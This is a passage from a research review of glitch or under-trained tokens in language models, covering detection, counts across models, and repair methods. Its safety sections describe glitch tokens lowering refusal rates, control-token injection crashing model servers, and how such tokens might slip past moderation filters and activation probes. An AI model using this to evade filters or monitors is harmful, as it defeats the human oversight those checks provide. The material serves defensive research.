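| Fails to repeat the token | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% |
| Repeats it but misspells it | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% |
| Only miscounts its characters | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% |
| Total | 22,026 | 15,878 | −28% |

The smaller model fails to repeat only about half of its glitch tokens. The larger model does better on every test, and the gap is by far the largest for counting. The two models have the same vocabulary, so many of the counting failures seem to reflect how well a model counts rather than how often it saw the token.

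Tang and colleagues defend the counting test by pointing out that at least 80–88% of each vocabulary passes it, so a failure reflects something about the particular token. But a token may fail because of its spelling rather than too little training. A long token, or one that repeats the same letter many times, is hard to count even for a model that has seen it often. Tang and colleagues also show that their ranking of repair methods stays the same without the counting test. This supports their comparison of the methods, but not the use of their total as a count of under-trained tokens.

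### Why the accuracy figures are not comparable

Each method's reported accuracy depends on what its developers count as a failure.

| Method | Tokens it tests | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | The 2% with the most suspicious vectors | Probability below 1% with all three repetition prompts |
| GlitchHunter | Tokens in suspicious clusters | Failing to repeat the token, spell it or count its characters |
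| GlitchProber | A random 10%, plus those the classifier flags | Failing one repetition prompt |
| GlitchMiner | Neighbours with high estimated entropy | Never the top prediction with three repetition prompts |
| GlitchQuiz | The whole vocabulary | Failing to repeat the token, spell it or count its characters |

Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 30% with every prompt, and a competing token 40%. GlitchMiner would count the first token as a glitch, but it would easily pass Land and Bartolo's test. Only GlitchHunter and GlitchQuiz count a token as a glitch if the model can repeat it but not spell it. GlitchMiner and Land and Bartolo's test both look for the exact vocabulary entry in the model's predictions, so a model that writes the right text with several shorter tokens can still fail. GlitchProber and GlitchQuiz would accept that answer because they check its text.

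Counts for Llama 2 7B vary widely with the definition used. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 tokens, GlitchMiner found 532 among the 2,000 it tested, and Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 in the whole vocabulary. Land and Bartolo tested the base model, while the other two studies tested the chat version, which may explain part of the difference. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, a method that found exactly Land and Bartolo's 20 tokens would have a recall of at most 0.3%, even if those were the only tokens missing from the training data.

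None of these definitions refers to training data. Among these studies, only Land and Bartolo's check on OLMo compares a method with actual token counts. Their method therefore has the strongest evidence that it finds under-trained tokens. The high recall of the other methods shows at most that they find tokens on which a model fails. Somebody who deploys a model may care mainly about those failures. But if a researcher wants to know which output embeddings are abnormal, using a list of tokens that a model cannot spell would mask thousands of entries with normal vectors.

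### Models with secret weights

Methods that use embeddings, activations or gradients require the model's weights. For closed models, researchers can use only the model's answers and, if the developer publishes it, the tokenizer.

Researchers can use a public tokenizer to guess which tokens are under-trained. Land and Bartolo searched Anthropic's public Claude 2 tokenizer for long tokens that are part of even longer ones, since BPE often leaves such fragments unused. Their candidates included "TrileptonPatTuple", a piece of "TrileptonPatTupleMC", and "BFrontend", a piece of "DVBFrontend". Claude 2.1 had trouble with some of them. None affected the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer, so such a list may be useless for a developer's next model.

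Open models that share a closed model's vocabulary are a better source of candidates. Land and Bartolo took strings that were under-trained in open models with the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and tried them on OpenAI's models. Every model they tested that was older than GPT-4o failed on many of the strings, and some then could not tell their wrong answer from the original. The method works only to the extent that the open and closed models' training data lack the same text.

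The wording of the prompt matters more when only the model's answer is visible, because a chatbot may correct what looks like a typing error or drop a space. Land and Bartolo therefore asked each model to reformat Python code containing a list of passwords, and told it never to change the passwords. They sometimes put a label before a token so the string would not begin with a space, because models often drop a space after a quotation mark even when the token is normal. They found that this prompt gave fewer false alarms than others.

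A tester who knows the vocabulary can also try every entry instead of guessing. Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way through OpenAI's interface. They set the models to always choose the most likely token and ran every test five times, since answers can still vary. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* uses a simpler test that tells the model to repeat the requested string and nothing else.

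If the tokenizer is secret too, testers can only try strings that are under-trained in other models, as Land and Bartolo did with Mistral's commercial models. Mistral's "large" model sometimes answered with internal control markers, which later appeared in the tokenizer of another Mistral model. To check whether a suspicious string is a single token, testers can add it to a request and see whether the reported token count rises by one. If it rises by more, the model receives the string as several tokens, and a failure to copy it has some other cause.

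A model's answers alone rarely show why it fails. A tester can narrow down the cause by asking a question whose answer doesn't contain the token, such as what a foreign word means. If the model translates the word correctly but cannot write it, the problem is more likely in the output embedding than the input embedding. If it fails at both, the token may be under-trained, or the model may not know the word. As a control, the tester can ask about the same word in a spelling that the tokenizer splits into several pieces.

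## How many are there in current models?

Published estimates differ by a factor of more than ten. Land and Bartolo found that 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary typically consists of severely under-trained tokens, which the model can hardly ever produce, even with about twenty examples to copy. Tang and colleagues counted an entry as a glitch token if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. They found that such tokens made up 11.9–19.5% of the vocabulary across ten models, with an average of 14.9%.

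Land and Bartolo found models both below and above their range. They confirmed only 6 under-trained tokens in Jamba (0.01% of its vocabulary) but 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B (1.6%). The Qwen figure is probably too low, because they tested only 2% of the entries and so could not have confirmed more than that.

### One vocabulary, two counts

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, and Tang and colleagues labelled 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though both models have 128,256 vocabulary entries. The table gives a rough breakdown of the 22,026.

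| Group of entries | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed by Land and Bartolo | 556 |
| The model repeats them but misspells them | 4,846 |
| The model only miscounts their characters | 5,447 |
| Types that Land and Bartolo excluded | up to about 1,300 |
| Outside the 2% they tested, but likely to fail their test | about 50 |
| Fail Tang and colleagues' repetition test, but would probably pass Land and Bartolo's | at least 9,800 |

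The spelling and counting figures come from Tang and colleagues, and the last three rows are estimates. Land and Bartolo tested 2,540 tokens, which is 2% of about 127,000, so they must have excluded roughly 1,300 entries. Most of these are probably parts of characters, since Jang and colleagues counted 1,224 incomplete tokens in Llama 3.1. The estimate of 50 depends on Llama resembling OLMo v1.7, where the top 2% contained about 92% of the failing tokens. The last row is the remainder, so it also includes any differences between the two Llama models.

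The spelling and counting tests therefore account for almost half of the gap. Failing them is weak evidence of under-training, because a model isn't given the letters in a token. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, which spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". The token is evidently part of "Beispiele", German for "examples", so the model seems to have learned its meaning but not its letters. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a LessWrong post, similarly reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes spelled a fragment as if it were the full word, probably because they had seen the fragment spelled out only as part of that word.

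The counting test is the least informative of the three. In the ten models Tang and colleagues studied, 15–29% of the glitch tokens failed only that test. For entries that contain just part of a character, the model had to count bytes instead, a skill that models can hardly learn from ordinary text.

Without the spelling and counting tests, the share of failing entries falls to 6.8–9.6%, averaging 8.1%. This is still far above Land and Bartolo's range because their repetition test includes many examples and uses a 1% threshold, which makes it much easier to pass than a plain instruction to copy the string exactly.

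Many of the failures also depend on the prompt. To prepare their repairs, Tang and colleagues tried twelve other prompts on Qwen3.8 27B's glitch tokens, four for each skill. The model failed all twelve for only about 30 of the 29,451 glitch tokens, leaving aside entries that no combination of other tokens can replace. It can pass some of these prompts by luck, for example when asked whether a token's length is within a given range, so the result doesn't put an upper limit on the number of untrained tokens.

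### Why one count cannot be converted into the other

A behavioural count of glitch tokens could also be used to estimate the number of severely under-trained tokens if the ratio between them were always about 40 to 1. This ratio can be checked against results from Fan and colleagues, who excluded the same types of entry as Land and Bartolo, then tested the rest with a single repetition prompt.

| Model | Land and Bartolo | Fan and colleagues | Ratio |
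|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20 (0.06%) | 4,743 (15%) | 237 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 53 (0.2%) | 1,020 (3%) | 19 |
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 (1.2%) | 29,831 (12%) | 9 |

The ratio varies widely between models, and the two measures rank the models differently. Llama 2 has the smallest share of severely under-trained tokens but the largest share of repetition failures. Fan and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions, which may explain part of the difference. Llama 2's vocabulary is also small, so most of its entries should be fairly common strings. Many of its 4,743 repetition failures are probably tokens that the model learned reasonably well but did not copy exactly when given that prompt.

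Two similar repetition tests can also disagree. Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 failures in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 1,682 more than Fan and colleagues found in the same model. Fan and colleagues had removed 229 entries before testing, which explains at most 229 of the difference. The rest must come from the prompts, the settings or the scoring.

Studies that use the same three kinds of task can also disagree. Li and colleagues asked models to repeat, spell and count, as Tang and colleagues did, but the 7,895 failing entries they collected make up only 4.3% of their three vocabularies. They tested different models, including GPT-4, but their total includes Llama 2's failures, and Zhang and colleagues found almost that many in Llama 2 alone with just a repetition test.

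These disagreements make trends over time hard to establish. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 glitch tokens in Mistral 7B v0.1 and 1,020 in v0.3, and attribute the fall to larger and broader training data. But Tang and colleagues found 3,058 repetition failures in v0.2, the version in between. Fan and colleagues' comparison of v0.1 and v0.3 is fairer because it uses the same test for both, but better instruction-following in v0.3 could have produced the same fall.

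### Counts for 2026 models

Tang and colleagues provide the most recent counts. The table shows their results for six models from 2026.

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails any test | Share of failures that are only miscounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) | 20% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 248,320 | 17,377 (7.0%) | 31,040 (12.5%) | 21% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 248,320 | 18,444 (7.4%) | 35,261 (14.2%) | 23% |
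| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) | 18% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 (9.0%) | 48,287 (18.4%) | 27% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) | 17% |

Repetition failures are similar across these models, but the glitch token totals vary more because the models differ in how well they spell and count. Qwen3.8 27B has the same vocabulary size and number of parameters as Qwen3.6 27B, but only 5% fewer glitch tokens and 3% fewer repetition failures.

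Mistral 7B v0.2 has the smallest vocabulary of the ten models, at 32,000 entries, but the highest share of glitch tokens, at 19.5%. A larger vocabulary therefore doesn't mean a larger share of glitch tokens. Mistral 7B v0.2 also has the fewest glitch tokens, at 6,240. The count is useful for working out how many entries to repair, while the share is more useful for comparing vocabularies.

These counts don't measure how many entries are severely under-trained. If Land and Bartolo's usual range of 0.1–1% still holds, Qwen3.8 has between about 250 and 2,500 such tokens. But that range comes from models released by 2024, and the match between tokenizer and training data may be better or worse in newer models.

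### Larger models usually fail on fewer tokens

The count also differs between models that share a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B and 462 in the 70B version. In the first generation of Gemma, the count was 3,161 for the 2B model and 800 for the 7B model. The 2B count is about four times the 7B count whichever of Land and Bartolo's scores is used to select the candidates.

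Size alone doesn't explain these differences, because some families show the opposite pattern. Llama 2 7B has 20 tokens and Llama 2 70B has 32, and GPT-2 XL also has more than GPT-2 Medium. The counts in both families are small, so a few tokens near the 1% threshold could change them considerably. Models in one family may also differ in how much text they trained on, and therefore in how often rare tokens appeared during training.

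Tang and colleagues tested repetition, spelling and counting separately. The number of tokens that Gemma 4 31B fails to repeat is only 7% lower than for the much smaller E4B. But the number it can repeat but not spell is 33% lower, and the number it can repeat and spell but miscounts is 51% lower. Llama 3.1 shows the same pattern. Most of the drop in total failures with model size therefore reflects better spelling and counting rather than better-trained vocabulary entries.

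The number of parameters that a model uses for each token may matter more than its total size. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It has 14% more glitch tokens than Qwen3.6 27B, which uses all its parameters. Again the gap is smallest for repetition, at 6%, so the extra computation seems to help mainly with letters.

### Reports on closed models

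Researchers cannot inspect the embeddings of GPT-5, GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5, so most of the evidence on these models comes from individual failures. Tang and colleagues cite reports on all three as signs that glitch tokens persist, but only the GPT-5 report clearly points to a vocabulary entry.

In that report, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the word for "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. GPT-5 answered "ആളുകൾ", which means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The Abkhaz word is a single token in GPT-5's vocabulary. Models can copy even nonsense when the tokenizer splits it into familiar pieces, so poor knowledge of Abkhaz would not explain the error. Because the answer was close in meaning, GPT-5 had probably seen the token in training but had not learned it well enough to reproduce it. This one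 example doesn't show how many other entries behave this way.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss shares its ordinary vocabulary with GPT-5, so it offers indirect evidence about the number of untrained entries in GPT-5. Finke found about 936 tokens with very short embeddings in gpt-oss, or about 0.5% of the 201,088 entries listed in its model card. All but 14 of these tokens are reserved markers, which ordinary text doesn't produce.

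The 0.5% falls within Land and Bartolo's range, but it counts a different set of tokens, since it includes reserved markers and leaves out tokens that occurred a few times and remained poorly learned. Many of the Chinese spam tokens that OpenAI's models failed to translate had long embeddings, so a search for short embeddings would miss them. GPT-5 also has different weights and may have trained on different text, so its percentage could be higher or lower.

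GPT-4o uses the same ordinary vocabulary. Land and Bartolo found that the single character 頃 appeared to make the model produce the end-of-text marker.

Tang and colleagues cite a bug report about an infinite repetition loop in GPT-6, but models can also get stuck on common words. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a 2026 post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes Claude Opus 4.6 writing "are" for about a thousand tokens during its reasoning. That word is too common to be under-trained. Someone replied that such loops are a known issue that also affected DeepSeek and OpenAI's Codex. Austin's Nerdy Things records a similar loop in Claude Opus 5, which wrote "Done." on 27 separate lines after drafting a suitable reply. To attribute the GPT-6 loop to a vocabulary entry, a tester would need to show that a particular token triggers it and that the same text tokenized differently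 does not.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes Claude continuing the user's message instead of answering it. A damaged vocabulary entry is unlikely to cause this behavior.

Faults in the software that runs a model can also produce nonsense. In February 2024, ChatGPT began giving users meaningless strings of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to an update that made some GPUs calculate incorrectly, so the model chose the wrong token numbers. OpenAI fixed this without changing the vocabulary, which was not at fault.

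## Do they weaken safety training and monitoring?

A model that misreads a token may answer the wrong question, or one that it should refuse. Developers teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests in a late stage of training, often called safety training, using examples of requests and suitable replies. Nearly all of these examples are ordinary text, so the model learns to refuse in the internal states that ordinary harmful requests produce. The hypothesis is that an under-trained token's abnormal vector can put the model into a state that safety training did not cover, where it refuses less reliably.

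A token can have this effect even if the model saw it earlier in training. GPT-4o's Chinese spam tokens would be an example if the spam occurred only in the first, broad stage.

Simple misreading is a less likely cause. If a model cannot read the word that makes a request harmful, it may not refuse, but it also cannot tell what information the user wants.

### Two measurements, 96% and 23%

Two studies with overlapping teams measured how often models give unsafe replies to requests that contain glitch tokens. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (August 2026), the average rate fell from 96.36% to 2.87% after the researchers repaired the tokens. They called their exploits straightforward and disclosed the results to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In *GlitchPatch* (October 2026), the average rate fell from 23.4% to 6.1% after repair.

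For the later study, Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. Each request contained a glitch token picked at random from all the ones they had found in that model. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged whether the replies were unsafe. In a check of 100 replies, it agreed with two human annotators 93% of the time. The table shows the share of unsafe replies without repair and with each of four repair methods.

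| Repair | Glitch tokens repaired | Mistral 7B | Qwen3.8 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.9% | 22.1% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | 26% | 28.3% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73% | 21.4% | 14.1% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| GlitchEdit | 60% | 12.7% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| GlitchPatch | 87% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 6.1% |

The October study also tested GlitchEdit, the repair from the August study, which changes the embeddings of glitch tokens. The rate after this repair was 2.87% in August and 8.8% in October, while the rate without repair fell from 96.36% to 23.4%. A stricter or more lenient judge cannot fully explain these differences, because it would have moved both rates in the same direction. Reply length cannot fully explain them either. The October study cut replies off after 64 tokens, or about 50 words, so it would have missed any that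 became harmful later, but that should have lowered both rates.

The choice of tokens could explain both changes. A random sample includes many tokens with mild faults, such as those whose characters the model miscounts, and these faults probably have little to do with safety. If the August study used tokens already known to have strong effects, its initial rate would be very high, and a repair designed for those tokens might work better on them than on a random sample. The study's abstract omits how the researchers chose the tokens and how many attempts they allowed per request. The October figure is therefore the better estimate for a typical glitch token, and the August figure may be closer to what an attacker who selects tokens can achieve.

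### The missing comparison

Neither the October safety test nor the August abstract gives the unsafe rate for the same requests without the glitch token, so nobody can tell how many of the unsafe replies the token caused. If a model would have answered 20% of the plain requests anyway, the token contributed little to the 23.4% rate, but if it would have answered only 2%, the token caused most of the unsafe replies.

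GlitchPatch's repair provides a partial control because it keeps the text of the request but encodes the glitch string as a different sequence of tokens. The unsafe rate then falls by about 17 percentage points. Since the wording is the same, the drop must come from the encoding. Tang and colleagues chose the new sequences by how well the models could repeat, spell and count them, so they did not tune the repair to produce refusals.

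The drop is even larger among the requests that the repair changed. For Qwen3.8, about 89% of glitch tokens have a replacement sequence, and the rest enter the model as before. If the unchanged requests still drew unsafe replies at the old rate of 22.1%, they would account for about 24 of the 49 remaining unsafe replies. The other 25 would come from roughly 890 changed requests, a rate of about 3%.

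However, the repaired requests still contain an odd string, which may itself affect the reply. Suppose the models would answer 15% of the plain requests, but an odd string split into familiar tokens makes them more cautious and lowers the rate to 6%. The glitch token would then raise the rate by only 8 points over the plain requests, compared with 17 over the repaired ones. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test each request in four versions: alone, with an ordinary word added, with the glitch token, and with the same string split into other tokens.

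The missing rate also makes it hard to compare models. Mistral 7B gives the most unsafe replies and Llama 3.1 70B the fewest, without repair and with every repair method. The two models may simply differ in how readily they answer harmful requests of any kind.

The judge adds some uncertainty to the lowest rates. Its labels differed from the annotators' on about 7% of replies, more than the 6.1% it labeled unsafe after repair. The true rate after repair could be much lower or noticeably higher. But the same judge scored the replies before and after repair, so its errors are unlikely to explain the fall from 23.4% to 6.1%.

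### How far the disturbance spreads

The same three models could still answer most questions about the text around a glitch token, which suggests that one abnormal vector does not put the whole model into a strange state. To check their repairs for side effects, Tang and colleagues placed 500 glitch tokens per model in sentences of 40–60 tokens and asked questions whose answers depended only on the other words. The models answered 87–92% of the questions correctly with the glitch tokens in place, and GlitchPatch's repair changed these scores by at most 0.2 percentage points.

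A single glitch token therefore hardly affects how well a model understands the words around it. This counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that the token confuses the model in general. In a weaker version, the token could still disrupt whatever triggers a refusal without affecting comprehension. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because one used neutral sentences and the other used harmful requests.

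The repair method GlitchCleaner repaired 73% of tokens but removed only a third of the unsafe replies, while GlitchEdit repaired 60% and removed 62% of the unsafe replies. If unsafe replies came only from the model misreading the token, GlitchCleaner should have removed more of them than GlitchEdit. GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch both replace the abnormal vector before it enters the first layer. GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber leave the vector in place and correct the processing inside the network, and they did worse on safety. This fits the idea that the vector itself weakens refusals. But Tang and colleagues describe GlitchEdit as targeting unsafe behaviour directly, which could explain its advantage over GlitchCleaner even if the vector doesn't weaken refusals.

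Even without repair, the models replied safely to about three quarters of the requests. Some of these replies were probably not refusals, since a model that misreads a request may write something harmless and irrelevant. The unsafe rate measures potential harm, so it can understate how often a glitch token disrupts a refusal.

### Transfer to other models

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* also reports that the effect transfers across model families and tokenizers, as well as to commercial models and the moderation systems that screen text for harmful content. This would make the attack more practical, because an attacker could find suitable strings in an open model and use them on a closed one.

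Transfer is easy to explain if the string is a single under-trained token in both models, which can happen when they share all or most of a vocabulary. It is much harder to explain when the second model's tokenizer splits the string, because that model then receives several familiar tokens and no abnormal vector. GPT-4 Turbo could repeat all the spam phrases that GPT-4o often failed on, because GPT-4 Turbo's tokenizer splits them. In GlitchPatch's tests, splitting a glitch string into other tokens made unsafe replies less frequent, whereas transfer across tokenizers would require the effect to survive the split.

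If a string still weakens refusals in a second model whose tokenizer splits it, something other than under-training must be responsible. The strange text might distract the model, or the model might have answered the plain request anyway. Comparing with the plain request therefore matters even more for claims about transfer than for results on the original model. Testers should also check how many tokens the second model receives for the string.

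### Control tokens that crash the server

Some special tokens cause a different security problem. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, Ding, Xu and colleagues showed that a plain text message containing control tokens could crash the software that runs a language model. Developers reserve these tokens for marking structure, such as the end of a user's turn or the place of an attached file. The software treated the tokens in the user's text as genuine and tried to process data that the message did not include.

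In some systems only the sender's request failed, but in others the whole server crashed, which can interrupt service for hundreds of people who share it. The researchers also used an automated tool to look for ways to read or change other users' conversations. They found none, but they had no access to the systems' internal code and recommended deeper research.

They reported the flaw in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and one of six open-source projects had fixed it. Four of the other projects had not responded, and one did not consider it a vulnerability. Meta classed it as a way for users to interrupt only their own service. Hugging Face, whose software many open models use, offers an option that keeps user text from turning into control tokens. Ding and colleagues found that almost no open models enable this option, and that servers fail to start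 when it is on.

These crashes happen in the software around the model, whatever the model has learned. Rare training data doesn't cause them, since models often see control tokens in training. The researchers trace the crashes to the mixing of commands and data in one stream, and compare them to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The remedy is to remove control tokens from user text or encode them as ordinary characters. Removing an under-trained token would be riskier, because it may be part of a real name or a piece of code.

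A model can treat a glitch token as a control token. DeepSeek's r1 sometimes treated " Nameeee", an ordinary vocabulary entry, as the marker that ends its reasoning. A filter that removes only genuine control tokens would let this string through.

### Filters with a different vocabulary

Many providers run a separate filter that checks requests or replies for harmful content. The filter is often a language model itself and may use a different tokenizer from the model it protects, so a string that is a single under-trained token for one may be a few ordinary tokens for the other. The table shows the possible results for a harmful request that contains such a string.

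| Filter reads the string | Main model reads the string | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | Correctly | Both safeguards work normally |
| Correctly | Wrongly | The filter can block the request even if the model would not refuse |
| Wrongly | Correctly | The filter may miss the request, but the model can refuse |
| Wrongly | Wrongly | Both safeguards may fail on the same request |

Using different tokenizers for the filter and the main model is partly an advantage, because the two are less likely to fail on the same string. The main danger is a string that is under-trained in the filter and hides the harmful part of a request from it, while the main model still understands the request. These outcomes follow from how tokenizers work, but only the transfer to moderation systems has been measured. The August study reports that transfer, though its abstract does not give separate rates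 for those systems.

A filter that checks replies should be less vulnerable than one that checks requests. Models can rarely write their own severely under-trained tokens, so a harmful reply will usually consist of ordinary text. The reply could still contain a string that is under-trained in the filter but not in the main model.

Some providers also have the main model check its own conversations, so the monitor and the monitored model use the same tokenizer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. In Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94%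 of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Self-assessment takes little extra compute because it reuses the internal results the model has already stored for the conversation. If a glitch token has distorted those results, the assessment relies on the distorted version. A separate filter with its own tokenizer would not share that fault. But the assessment also covers Claude's reply, so a plainly harmful answer could reveal the problem even if Claude misread part of the request. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several, which limits the damage from a shared fault. The reported scores cover misuse in general and do not measure this risk.

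### Monitors that read internal activity

Other monitors examine the model's activations instead of its text. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from harmful and harmless examples. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Probes form the system's first layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, automated investigation and human responders.

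A probe is reliable only on activations similar to those in its training data. In the simplest case, it multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose harmless training examples have the activations (0, 0), harmful ones have (1, 0), and the threshold is 2. Probes with the weights (4, 0) and (4, −3) both give harmful examples a score of 4. There is no way to tell from the training data which probe is better, because the second activation is always 0.

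If a glitch token shifts a harmful request to (1, 1), the first probe still gives 4 and raises the alarm, but the second gives 1 and misses the request. A probe with weights (4, 3) would give a harmless text at (0, 1) a score of 3, causing a false alarm. Developers often penalize large weights during training, which favours the first probe, so a glitch token will not necessarily make a well-built probe miss a harmful request.

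Zhang and colleagues, who developed GlitchProber, have tested one part of this argument. They found that glitch tokens produce unusual activations when a model has to repeat a single token. In a long conversation, most of the activations that a monitor reads would belong to other words, and the sentence experiment suggests that a glitch token disturbs those very little. It is still unknown whether the remaining disturbance is enough to make a safety probe give a wrong result.

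The probe's design should also matter. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* compares probes from two companies. Anthropic's read all the model's layers, cover both the request and the reply, and look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's read one middle layer, cover only the request, and look for cyberattacks. A probe that covers only the request is more likely to miss an attack hidden by a misread token, because it doesn't check the reply for harm. In Google DeepMind's tests, other known kinds of attack got past each method more than 1% of the time, so glitch tokens would be one weakness among several.

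More elaborate tools translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They used activations from text that resembles ordinary training data, where severely under-trained tokens would rarely occur.

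The tool's describing model receives an activation in the place where a token's embedding would normally go. Before it was trained on such inputs, it produced nonsense. This closely resembles what happens when a model reads an untrained token, although an activation from a middle layer differs more from a normal embedding than many glitch tokens' embeddings do.

Even on normal text, the finished tool sometimes makes false claims about what a model has read. Its descriptions usually get the general theme right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Users who look for this repetition would probably disregard a strange description at a single glitch token. They could also check how well the second model reconstructs the activation, since a poor reconstruction would suggest that the description is unreliable. The tool rescales every activation to the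 same length, so it cannot detect a token whose activation is abnormal only in length.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says such tools are becoming more important because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. This is an assessment of their general reliability, not evidence that they are vulnerable to glitch tokens.

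Tools that describe activations with lists of vocabulary entries are also subject to the distortions of vocabulary projection. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved lens that calculates the list and then filters out spurious tokens. Some of these tokens may be under-trained, but tokens can be spurious for other reasons too.

The effect of glitch tokens on activation-based monitors is inferred from known facts, and no study appears to have measured it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Researchers could easily test this one by running a monitor on harmful requests with a glitch token, without it, and with the same string split into other tokens, then comparing how many requests the monitor catches in each case. Until then, operators who have a list of their model's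 glitch tokens can check each request for those token IDs and send any that match to a second filter with a different tokenizer.

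## How can they be prevented or repaired?

Developers can prevent most under-trained tokens before training by changing the vocabulary or the training text. After training, they can alter the model's weights or activations, or change the tokens it receives.

### Checks that need only the tokenizer and the text

The most direct way to prevent under-trained tokens is to build the tokenizer from the text the model will train on. GPT-NeoX's developers did this, and the model has very few such tokens.

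Before training a model, developers can also run the check for unreachable entries that researchers use when looking for under-trained tokens. At that stage, developers can still correct the splitting rule at fault or give the slots to useful strings. Fan and colleagues found 224 unreachable entries in Llama 2 7B. The check misses entries that are reachable but rare, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

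### Removing fragments while building the vocabulary

Matching the data still leaves the fragments that BPE creates on the way to longer tokens. Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, present a version of BPE that removes them as it goes. Each time Picky BPE merges two tokens $x_1$ and $x_2$, it calculates what share of each token's occurrences the merge uses up. For the first token, the share is

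$$\text{IoS}(x_1) = \frac{f(x_1,x_2)}{f(x_1)}$$

where $f(x_1,x_2)$ is the number of times the pair occurs and $f(x_1)$ is the number of times the token occurs. (IoS stands for "intersection over self".) If the share reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, Picky BPE removes the token from the vocabulary.

Suppose "entucky" occurs 1,000 times, 980 of them after "K". When BPE merges the two into "Kentucky", the new token replaces 98% of the occurrences of "entucky", so "entucky" is removed from the vocabulary. "K" stays because it occurs in many other words.

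A fragment shared by several common words takes longer to remove. Suppose "ould" occurs 1,000 times: 450 in "would", 350 in "could", 180 in "should" and 20 elsewhere. The first merge uses 45% of the occurrences. The second uses 350 of the remaining 550, or 64%. "ould" is removed only after the third merge, which uses 180 of the remaining 200, or 90%. A removed token can return if it later becomes frequent enough to merge again.

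To tokenize new text, Picky BPE repeats the merges and removals in their original order. "entucky" can therefore still form as a step toward "Kentucky", but it splits again if no "K" precedes it.

Chizhov and colleagues tested the method on translation models. With a shared English and German vocabulary of 8,192 entries, a threshold of 0.9 removed 160 tokens and a threshold of 0.6 removed 805. The removed tokens included fragments such as " Chicag", " algorith" and "omenclature", and whole words such as " renovated" and " overcoat" replaced some of them. The same text needed 0.3–1.1% fewer tokens, and translation quality stayed about the same or improved slightly.

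In a larger English vocabulary, most of the removed tokens were rare and had short input vectors, while the tokens that replaced them had ordinary frequencies and vector lengths. This is good evidence that the method removes the right entries. However, the models were small and trained on only one to four million sentence pairs, and Chizhov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test a large language model.

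Picky BPE also relies on counts from the tokenizer's training data. It would probably remove the fragment " TheNitrome", but it would keep " TheNitromeFan" even if the model's training data never contained that name.

### Counting every token before training

Counting how often each token occurs in the final training data catches both problems. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes such an audit for LightningLM, a family of models with a 131,072-token vocabulary and a strong focus on Indian languages. A large group of those tokens never occurred in the training text.

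Some of these entries were digits in Indian scripts, but the source texts used the digits 0 to 9 even in passages otherwise written in an Indian script. Others were for tab indentation and the two-character Windows line ending, which earlier processing had removed from the code.

Shravan corrected the text without changing the vocabulary. He replaced ordinary digits next to Indian script with the matching native ones, about 4.7 million times. For the code tokens, he added source code from operating-system kernels, firmware and other software where tabs and Windows line endings are common. Every numeral, tab and line-ending token then occurred in the data.

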